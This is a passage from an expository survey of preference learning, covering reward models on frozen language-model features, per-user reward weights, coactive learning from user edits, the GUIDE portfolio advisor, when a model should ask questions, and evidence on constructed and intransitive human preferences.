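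Training a reward model changes its features h as well as its weights w, whereas a designer chooses the features of a linear utility and a kernel fixes its features before the first comparison. When h changes, the likelihood is no longer convex, and the earlier bounds on the number of comparisons don't apply. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming a linear utility on known features, as *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) and *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) both do. This assumption fits a reward model only if the developer freezes the network and trains w alone.

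With a frozen network, the linear utility w·h(x) is also a kernelized utility with the kernel K(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′), so the two families coincide. Freezing also saves computation. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) points out that a language model already computes its embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) while it writes, so a reward model that takes them as input needs very little extra computation. The function applied to the embeddings can also be non-linear. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves that a multilayer network on embeddings can learn to predict preferences accurately if the true utility is regular enough, though this doesn't show that it needs fewer comparisons than a linear layer.

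A reward model's scores are harder to interpret than the car buyer's utility. The entries of w are weights on hidden features that have no names. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change any prediction, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its score as an absolute utility.

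### Separate weights for each person

A standard reward model learns one weight vector w from everyone's comparisons. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each person their own weights on a shared set of learned features. The method first fits the features and weights together to comparisons from many people. For a new user, it freezes the features and fits only that person's weights, which is a convex problem with few unknowns.

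One experiment used a small language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, trained on about 61,000 pairs of responses. Each simulated user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as length or the number of adverbs. The learner wasn't given these properties and had to learn its own features. It then received ten comparisons from each of 500 new users.

| What the learner adapted to the new user | Accuracy on new comparisons |
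|---|---|
| 32 weights on features learned from distinguishable people | about 70% |
| final layer of an ordinary reward model | no better than without adapting |
| network with 3 or 5 hidden layers | poor |
| nothing; a large language model read the ten comparisons | about chance |

The second row suggests that the quality of a linear layer's predictions is limited by the features it uses. An ordinary reward model learns what people agree on, and its features may not capture what they disagree about. Barreto and colleagues blame the number of parameters for the result in the third row. Two adjacent hidden layers of 32 units have 1,024 connections between them, compared with 32 weights in the linear version. The results in the last row come from Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which are now old, so current models might do better.

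This direct comparison of linear and non-linear versions favours the linear one, because every simulated user's utility was a weighted sum of the 13 properties. The larger network therefore had no non-linear preferences to learn. In a second test, the "users" were existing reward models trained on human preferences, and each provided 50 comparisons. The personal weights matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases, but this test didn't include the non-linear versions.

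Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how well performance on the training data carries over to new users. With a fixed number of people, part of the error remains no matter how many comparisons each person makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different randomly chosen person.

Results with people are more mixed. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also learns each person's weights on shared features, and chooses comparisons that reduce uncertainty about those weights. Some participants preferred the personalized response almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent, possibly because the features covered only a few attributes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that personal weights improved predictions of how highly someone would rate a response but not of how they would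 rank the responses, so the improvement doesn't help a learner that only has to pick the best response.

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) uses a linear utility to choose which product reviews a shopper sees. It clusters the embeddings of review sentences and uses the clusters as features. A frozen language model writes the summaries, and the method updates the shopper's weights from ratings of each summary. In a human study, people preferred summaries tailored to a given scenario over generic ones in 69.9 per cent of comparisons. This shows that suitable weights help, but the study was separate from the experiments on learning them from feedback.

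### Gaussian processes with text

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) estimates the uncertainty of a trained reward model. It applies the Laplace approximation to the last part of the network, about 512 parameters, keeps the rest frozen, and uses the resulting variance to choose comparisons. If that last part is a single linear layer with input h(x), the model is a Gaussian process with the kernel h(x)·h(x′). As before, the variance can't be used to detect that a feature is missing.

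A more flexible kernel can need far more comparisons as the number of features grows. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, Kayal and colleagues' regret bound implies that halving the average regret takes 64 times as many comparisons with ten features and about 28,000 times as many with 32. Their restaurant test used a squared-exponential kernel on embeddings with 32 numbers each, but it was much easier than this bound suggests because there were only 275 restaurants to choose from.

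Language models also make it possible to combine user initiative with a Gaussian process, which the earlier mixed-initiative studies did not do. In *LILO* (2025), the user comments freely on the results so far, and a language model translates the comments into comparisons. A Gaussian process learns the utility from these comparisons and helps choose what to try next. One sentence can produce many comparisons that all depend on the language model's reading of it. If that reading is wrong, a response model that assumes independent errors will be far too confident.

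*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) presents a method for helping people choose a language model from a large collection. Before any feedback, its Gaussian process gives every model the same expected utility and variance, so the user first has to describe in words what she wants. She then compares the responses of two models at a time. In human studies, the method did better than the baseline on quality and budget.

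### Edits as coactive feedback

People who ask a language model to write an email often edit the draft before sending it. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) treat the edited text as the user's improved option, so each edit provides a comparison without the user being asked for one.

Their theorem extends the coactive regret bound from the perceptron to any method that learns from comparisons:

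REG_T ≤ (1/αT)(Σ ξₜ + L_T)

L_T is the sum of the utility gaps in the comparisons that the method predicted wrongly before seeing them. The learner always offers the response it scores highest, so it never predicts that the user's edit is better. Each improvement the user makes therefore counts in full towards L_T. For the perceptron, L_T is at most 2R‖w*‖√T, which gives the earlier bound. No such limit is known for a large neural network, so the theorem shows that the network must keep L_T small but doesn't prove that it will.

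Their algorithm, CoRLL, has four steps:

1. Generate one or more responses and offer the one with the highest estimated utility.
2. Receive the user's improved version.
3. Record that the improved version is preferred to the original.
4. Update the language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

With DPO, the estimated utility of a response depends on how much more probable it has become than under the original model.

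The experiments used a second language model, the "expert", in place of a user. In the main version, the expert wrote five responses, discarded any that were no better than the learner's, and returned the worst of the rest. Tucker and colleagues compared this with dueling feedback, in which the expert only chose between two of the learner's own responses. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model beat the untrained one.

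| Task | Improved responses | Improved responses with errors | Dueling feedback, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| Helpful assistant | 59% | 59% | 54% |

The learner was robust to errors in the comparisons. Late in training, when its responses had become hard to improve, more than 35 per cent of the comparisons for summaries and 45 per cent of those for the assistant were wrong.

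The advantage over dueling feedback is less surprising, since the expert supplied a completely new response from a better model, which is much more than a person supplies by fixing two sentences. CoRLL also learned when the expert rewrote only the last 5 to 20 tokens, but the table's win rates don't cover that case.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* argues that an edit provides a comparison, an example to imitate, and an amount of editing to minimize. The paper assumes that the odds of a user changing one response into another, rather than the reverse, match the two responses' relative probabilities under the ideal policy. It shows that, under this assumption, edits follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a response's utility equal to minus the expected amount of editing.

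The paper then tests several ways of learning from the same edits. Language models again played the users. Thorough users corrected everything they disliked, while partial users corrected only some of it. The table shows how much editing a thorough user then had to do, relative to the length of the response.

| Training | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
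|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons only (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitating the edited text works badly for summaries when the edits are partial, because the text is still far from what the user wants. But training on comparisons alone made summaries worse than no training at all when the edits came from thorough users. Combining imitation with comparisons was far better for summaries, though not for emails.

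The last method switches between the three trained models according to how much editing each one's outputs have needed so far. The paper recommends it because it has the smallest worst-case gap to the best method, but that gap is 0.159, effectively the same as the 0.161 for training on both at once.

### GUIDE: a linear utility behind a conversation

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) helps people choose an investment portfolio and keeps the utility outside the language model. The utility is a weighted sum of scores on dimensions such as attitude to risk. Each dimension combines several measured features of the portfolio. The language model proposes new dimensions during the conversation, phrases the questions and interprets free text.

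GUIDE represents its uncertainty with 200 sample weight vectors, each with a probability that it updates after every answer. Suppose portfolio A's utility is 0.2 higher than B's under one sample and 0.2 lower under another. Under GUIDE's response model, the user then has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A if the first sample is right and a 40 per cent chance if the second is. If she chooses A, the ratio of the first sample's probability to the second's is multiplied by 1.5. When a few samples hold most of the probability, GUIDE draws a new set around them and checks it against all the earlier answers.

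GUIDE also lets users state rules, which a weighted sum can't express. A hard rule, such as "nothing above 40 per cent risk", removes every portfolio that breaks it from the final choice. A soft rule lowers the probability of the samples that conflict with it. If the user's choices keep violating a hard rule, GUIDE turns it into a soft one.

GUIDE chooses questions by calculating how much each answer should reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. This gives a common scale for comparisons, questions about rules and questions about which dimension matters more. Uncertainty about the weights counts only if it could change the ranking, including the order of two bad portfolios. GUIDE also lowers the score of question types that have recently revealed little.

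It stops when uncertainty about the ranking has stayed low for several rounds and the top recommendation has not changed after a few comparisons designed to overturn it.

The evaluation used 75 portfolios and five types of investor played by a language model, with 50 runs for each. The table shows the average regret.

| Method | After 1 question | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |
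| Comparisons, new dimensions and survey data | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Comparisons and survey data | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| Comparisons only | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| OPEN (earlier system, comparisons) | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL (earlier system, yes-or-no questions) | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute GUIDE's good start to both the new dimensions and the survey data on typical investors' preferences. But the survey data made no difference without the new dimensions, so discovering what the investor cares about seems to matter most.

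The wider range of questions helped very little after five questions and made results worse after fifteen. Tiwari and colleagues think late questions of a different type disturbed estimates that were already good. A good stopping rule would prevent this, but every run lasted fifteen questions, so the evaluation doesn't show whether GUIDE would have stopped in time. The investors were simulated and their hidden utilities were linear, so the rules had little to add.

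### When is a question worth asking?

A language model can ask what the user wants or simply guess. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this choice. A user has n yes-or-no preferences about a response, and the model asks about k of them and guesses the rest. If B guesses are wrong, her utility is

n − k − B

The score is the number of preferences that the model gets right without asking. Asking a question lowers the score by as much as a correct guess raises it, so a question is worthwhile only if the answer improves the model's guesses about other preferences.

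A user's preferences are related because users fall into two groups. The typical member of one group would answer "no" to everything, and the typical member of the other "yes". Each of a user's preferences differs from the group's typical answer with probability p. Suppose there are n = 10 preferences, the groups are equally large and p = 0.1. Without a question, the model gets five preferences right on average, for a utility of 5. After one question, it guesses that the other nine match the answer, and each guess is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the utility rises to 7.4. A second question lowers it to 6.6. If p = 0.4, even the first question lowers the utility, from 5 to 4.7, because one answer is weak evidence about the other preferences.

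If 90 per cent of users belong to one group and p is again 0.1, guessing the majority's preferences gives an average utility of 8.2, and asking one question lowers it to 7.4. Asking nothing is therefore the best policy on average. But under that policy, members of the majority have nine of their ten preferences met on average, while members of the minority have only one met.

Park and colleagues then give more weight to the users who do worst. In the two-group model, adding weight can at first raise the best number of questions, but enough weight lowers it again. Asking about everything treats users equally but leaves them all with zero utility.

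They also tested the idea on the rankings of ten types of sushi that Bonilla and colleagues had used, counting each person's top two as liked. Each question lowered utility by 0.3 of what a correct guess added. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As the worst-off people were given more weight, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten. It didn't fall again because, with this smaller penalty, a person who answers all ten questions still has a utility of 7.

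The model assumes that answering questions is equally burdensome for everyone and that the language model has an accurate estimate of how preferences are distributed. If the language model underestimates how many people have unusual tastes, it will ask too few questions, and most of the harm will fall on those people.

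## What if the person has no stable utility function?

All the methods so far assume that a person's answers come from one fixed utility function. They treat conflicting answers as the result of noise, a missing feature or a kernel that is too simple, and assume that more answers will bring the estimate closer to the true function. Many psychologists think that often no such function exists.

### Preferences made up on the spot

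In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that people often construct their preferences while they answer. One experiment took place in a Las Vegas casino, where people compared two bets:

- The safe bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24.
- The long shot had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5.

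Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. But when they had to name a selling price for each, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safe bet reversed their order and put a higher price on the long shot.

Preferences probably reverse because naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chances of winning. Such reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like dinners and movie passes. Sceptical economists mostly failed to eliminate the effect with better incentives and clearer instructions, but it did disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

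Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) argue in *Constructive processes in decision making* that people also work out how to choose as they go along, changing their approach as they learn more about the problem. In *Constructive consumer choice processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) attribute this to limited mental capacity. Slovic expects it mainly in important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a home or car.

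### When the learner chooses the questions

If the preferences a person expresses depend on how they are asked, the learner's choice of questions affects what it learns, not only how quickly it learns. Slovic describes a study of two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the two, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally good. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A linear learner would therefore put much more weight on lives saved if it asked people to choose than if it asked them to fill in a missing figure, and it isn't obvious which weight is right.

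The lack of a stable utility function is a problem for methods that mix types of question. GUIDE, for example, combines comparisons with questions about which dimension matters more. If a person's answers to each type of question imply different weights, the combined estimate may not match any of them.

Comparisons alone can also mislead an active learner, because it often queries pairs that it predicts are nearly tied. In another of Slovic's experiments, people adjusted pairs of options until the two were equally good, and later chose between them. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute, rather than choosing at random.

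Suppose a buyer's matching answers imply a weight of 0.6 on boot space and 0.4 on fuel economy. When she chooses between two cars, she takes the roomier one unless the other's utility under those weights is higher by more than 0.5. If the two cars in each question differ by a total of 5 points across the two features, a binary search will settle on a weight of 0.7 for boot space. Asking the same questions again won't help, because her bias is the same every time. With a total difference of 10 points, the search would settle on 0.65, so larger differences reduce the bias.

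### Why a richer kernel can't represent a cycle

Imagine three cars, X at $24,000, Y at $23,000 and Z at $22,000, each slightly better equipped than the next cheapest. The buyer thinks the extra equipment is worth $1,000, so she prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But she balks at paying $2,000 more, so she prefers Z to X. No utility function can represent this cycle, and a kernel doesn't help, because the three difference vectors always add up to zero:

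(φ(X) − φ(Y)) + (φ(Y) − φ(Z)) + (φ(Z) − φ(X)) = 0

If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can fit all three preferences. Each preference requires a positive utility gap, but the three gaps add up to zero whatever the features and weights. Even Domshlak and Joachims's kernel, which can represent every preference order, can't represent this cycle.

If the buyer repeats her three answers many times, a Gaussian process with any kernel estimates the same utility for all three cars, meaning that she is indifferent between them, and the uncertainty in this estimate keeps shrinking.

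### A kernel on pairs

The alternative is to give up on utilities and learn a function of two options, g(A, B), which is positive if the person prefers A to B. The only requirement is that swapping the options reverses the sign:

g(A, B) = −g(B, A)

A utility is the special case g(A, B) = U(A) − U(B). Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, use a kernel that measures the similarity between two comparisons:

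K_pair((A, B), (C, D)) = K(A, C)K(B, D) − K(A, D)K(B, C)

The first term is large if A resembles C and B resembles D, and the second is large if A resembles D and B resembles C.

If X, Y and Z are unrelated, K is 1 for a car with itself and 0 for two different cars. K_pair is then 1 for each of the buyer's comparisons with itself and 0 for two different comparisons. The maximum-margin solution is g(X, Y) = g(Y, Z) = g(Z, X) = 1, which fits all three preferences in the cycle.

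Waegeman, Pahikkala and colleagues (2011) prove in *A kernel-based framework for learning graded relations from data* that with a suitable K, such as the squared-exponential kernel, this method can approximate any continuous g that changes sign when the options are swapped. They add that the theorem doesn't establish how likely the learner is to find the right function from the training data.

This flexibility requires more feedback. If the buyer prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a learner that models a utility infers that she prefers X to Z. A learner that uses the kernel on pairs keeps its prediction for X against Z at 50 per cent until it asks her to compare them, if the three cars are unrelated. A utility for 1,000 cars consists of 1,000 numbers, while g has 499,500, one for each pair. In simulations by Chau and colleagues, the ordinary Gaussian process did better when a single utility generated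 the data and comparisons were scarce. The kernel on pairs generally did better when different pairs followed different utilities.

They also tested the method on real data. The table shows the share of held-out results each method predicted correctly.

| Data | Kernel on pairs | Gaussian process utility | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights between chameleons | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Fights between lizards | 83% | 80% | 77% |
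| American football games | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| Which paper cites which | 74% | 66% | 62% |

Cycles can't be the only reason the Gaussian process utility did badly. The logistic regression in the last column is trained on every contest in both orders, which makes its weights on the two contestants equal and opposite. It is therefore a linear utility and can't represent a cycle, yet it beat the Gaussian process utility by 20 points on the chameleons and was the best method on football. Also, none of the data are people's preferences, although Chau and colleagues take these results as support for the view that real preference data rarely fit a single ranking.

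More basically, there may be no best option to recommend. Whichever of X, Y and Z the learner offers, the buyer prefers another, so regret is undefined. The learner could offer the car that beats the most others, but here each car beats exactly one. A cycle among cars she would never buy doesn't matter, as long as some other car beats them all. Chau and colleagues cite a study of search engines in which cases with no overall winner were far more common than cases with a winner.

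### Letting people choose more than one option

People may also seem inconsistent because they have to choose between options that they can't compare. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, let the user keep several options from a list. A choice function specifies which options she keeps from any list. If she rejects an option, she prefers at least one of those she kept, but she needn't say which.

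One model assumes that the person has several utilities. Someone buying a laptop, for example, may care about speed and weight without knowing how to trade one against the other. She rejects a laptop only if another on the list is better on every utility. Because the utilities are unknown, the learner fits a separate Gaussian process to each and uses cross-validation to choose how many there are.

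Let a and b be the gaps between two options on two utilities, in units of the noise. The probability that the user keeps both is

1 − Φ(a)Φ(b) − Φ(−a)Φ(−b)

She keeps both options 73 per cent of the time when each is better by 1 on one utility, but only 27 per cent of the time when one option is better by 1 on both utilities.

Benavoli and colleagues tested this on five datasets in which every item had three measured outputs, such as the roughness, strength and stretch of a 3D-printed part. They generated choices between pairs by treating the outputs as utilities. Their model predicted 88 to 93 per cent of held-out choices and correctly found three utilities every time. The other methods had to pick one option from every pair, so when the outputs disagreed, the researchers chose a winner by majority vote or by a coin toss. With majority votes, an ordinary Gaussian process utility reached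 83 to 93 per cent and the kernel on pairs 80 to 90 per cent.

The model's success is unsurprising because the choices came from exactly the rule it assumes. The other result is more interesting because majority votes among three criteria can produce cycles, yet a method that allows cycles did no better than one that doesn't.

A choice function also leaves the final choice to the user, because it recommends a set of options. With several unrelated utilities, that set can include most of the catalogue, because the chance that one of two options beats the other on every utility falls from 50 per cent with two utilities to 6 per cent with five.

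### How often do people really prefer in cycles?

A person's choices can form a cycle over time even if their preferences are never cyclical. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever place is closest to where she has just taught. Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences on any given day form a consistent order, so a learner that recorded the day could represent them with a utility function.

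If a person follows some order each time she answers, the probabilities that she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 2, because no order satisfies all three. Regenwetter and colleagues checked limits of this kind in 107 datasets from earlier experiments. Twelve datasets exceeded them, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But these datasets pooled the answers of many people, which can hide cycles. If half the people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half have the reverse preferences, every pooled proportion is 50 per cent.

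Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to separate cyclic preferences from noise. People tend to be slower when two options are close in value, which is also when they make the most mistakes. They infer that someone prefers A to B only if, for every time limit, she chose A at least as often as B among the answers she gave within that limit.

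They applied this to two experiments in which 90 people chose repeatedly between lotteries. On average, 19 per cent of the cycles that the method could test were intransitive in one experiment and 14 per cent in the other. One person usually preferred a 41 per cent chance of $400 to a 38 per cent chance of $425, and the second lottery to a 35 per cent chance of $450, but usually preferred the third to the first. The most common cycles were of this kind, in which people accept small trade-offs one at a time but not all at once, so a learner that compares only neighbouring options would never detect them.

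Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of intransitive preferences, which seems too strong. Their theorem concerns exact probabilities, but this person answered each question only about 20 times. One of the three preferences rests on a 60 per cent majority, and a fair coin tossed 20 times has about a one in four chance of landing heads at least 12 times. Both experiments were also designed to study intransitivity, so the rate of intransitive preferences in ordinary purchases could be quite different.

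The wider literature is divided on whether people's preferences are transitive. Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of a classic lottery experiment in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and found that the majority choices of many participants formed predictable cycles. *Risky decision making* reports that other recent attempts failed to reproduce the original pattern. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) describes violations of transitivity as rare and disputed.

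### The case for keeping a utility

Cycles seem to be a smaller problem than Slovic's reversals. In one experiment he describes, people reversed their preferences 40 to 50 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of those reversals involved intransitive preferences. The other 90 per cent came from changing the type of question. A learner that asks only for comparisons avoids most of these contradictions, although it still learns only the preferences people express when making comparisons.

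A utility can also be a useful summary even if it doesn't describe anything that existed before the questions. The linear utility in the heart transplant study predicted people's answers well enough to be helpful. Someone with cyclical preferences can lose money by paying for one swap after another until she is back to the option she started with, so she may be glad of a rule that prevents this.

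Slovic doesn't reject utilities. He describes a proposal, which he co-authored, to value environmental projects by helping people build a utility over several attributes. The researchers would help people construct a defensible set of values rather than try to uncover an existing one. On this view, a good utility is one that the person would still endorse after seeing what it implies, so predicting her first answers is not the only test.

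### When the user can change her mind

User-initiated feedback suits this view, because people can revise what they said earlier. But most of the learners described so far treat a revision as more noisy evidence. If a buyer says ten times that she prefers A to B and then changes her mind, a Gaussian process needs ten opposite answers before it is neutral again. The Preference Perceptron adapts faster when A and B are the only cars in stock, because it stops changing its weights once it offers A. A single correction then makes it neutral. The simplest remedy is to let her withdraw a statement, so that the learner can delete the comparison and refit the utility.

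Revised answers are not independent, though. Regenwetter and colleagues put little weight on their pooled results partly because some of the experiments let people change earlier choices. If a buyer reviews ten answers and makes them agree, the learner has a more coherent account of what she wants, but it shouldn't treat the answers as ten independent observations.

The preferences people volunteer also depend on what they have seen. Viappiani and colleagues assumed that the suggestions in their housing study reminded students of preferences they already had. If people construct preferences on the spot, some of the suggestions may have created new preferences instead. The students' final choices don't show which happened, because the students searched the full database for their favourite home only after using the system.

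A designer could test for this by randomly assigning similar users to groups that see different first lists. If the lists only remind people of what they already want, the groups' average utilities should converge as feedback accumulates. If the groups stay apart even after everyone has seen the same range of options, the first list helped shape what they want.
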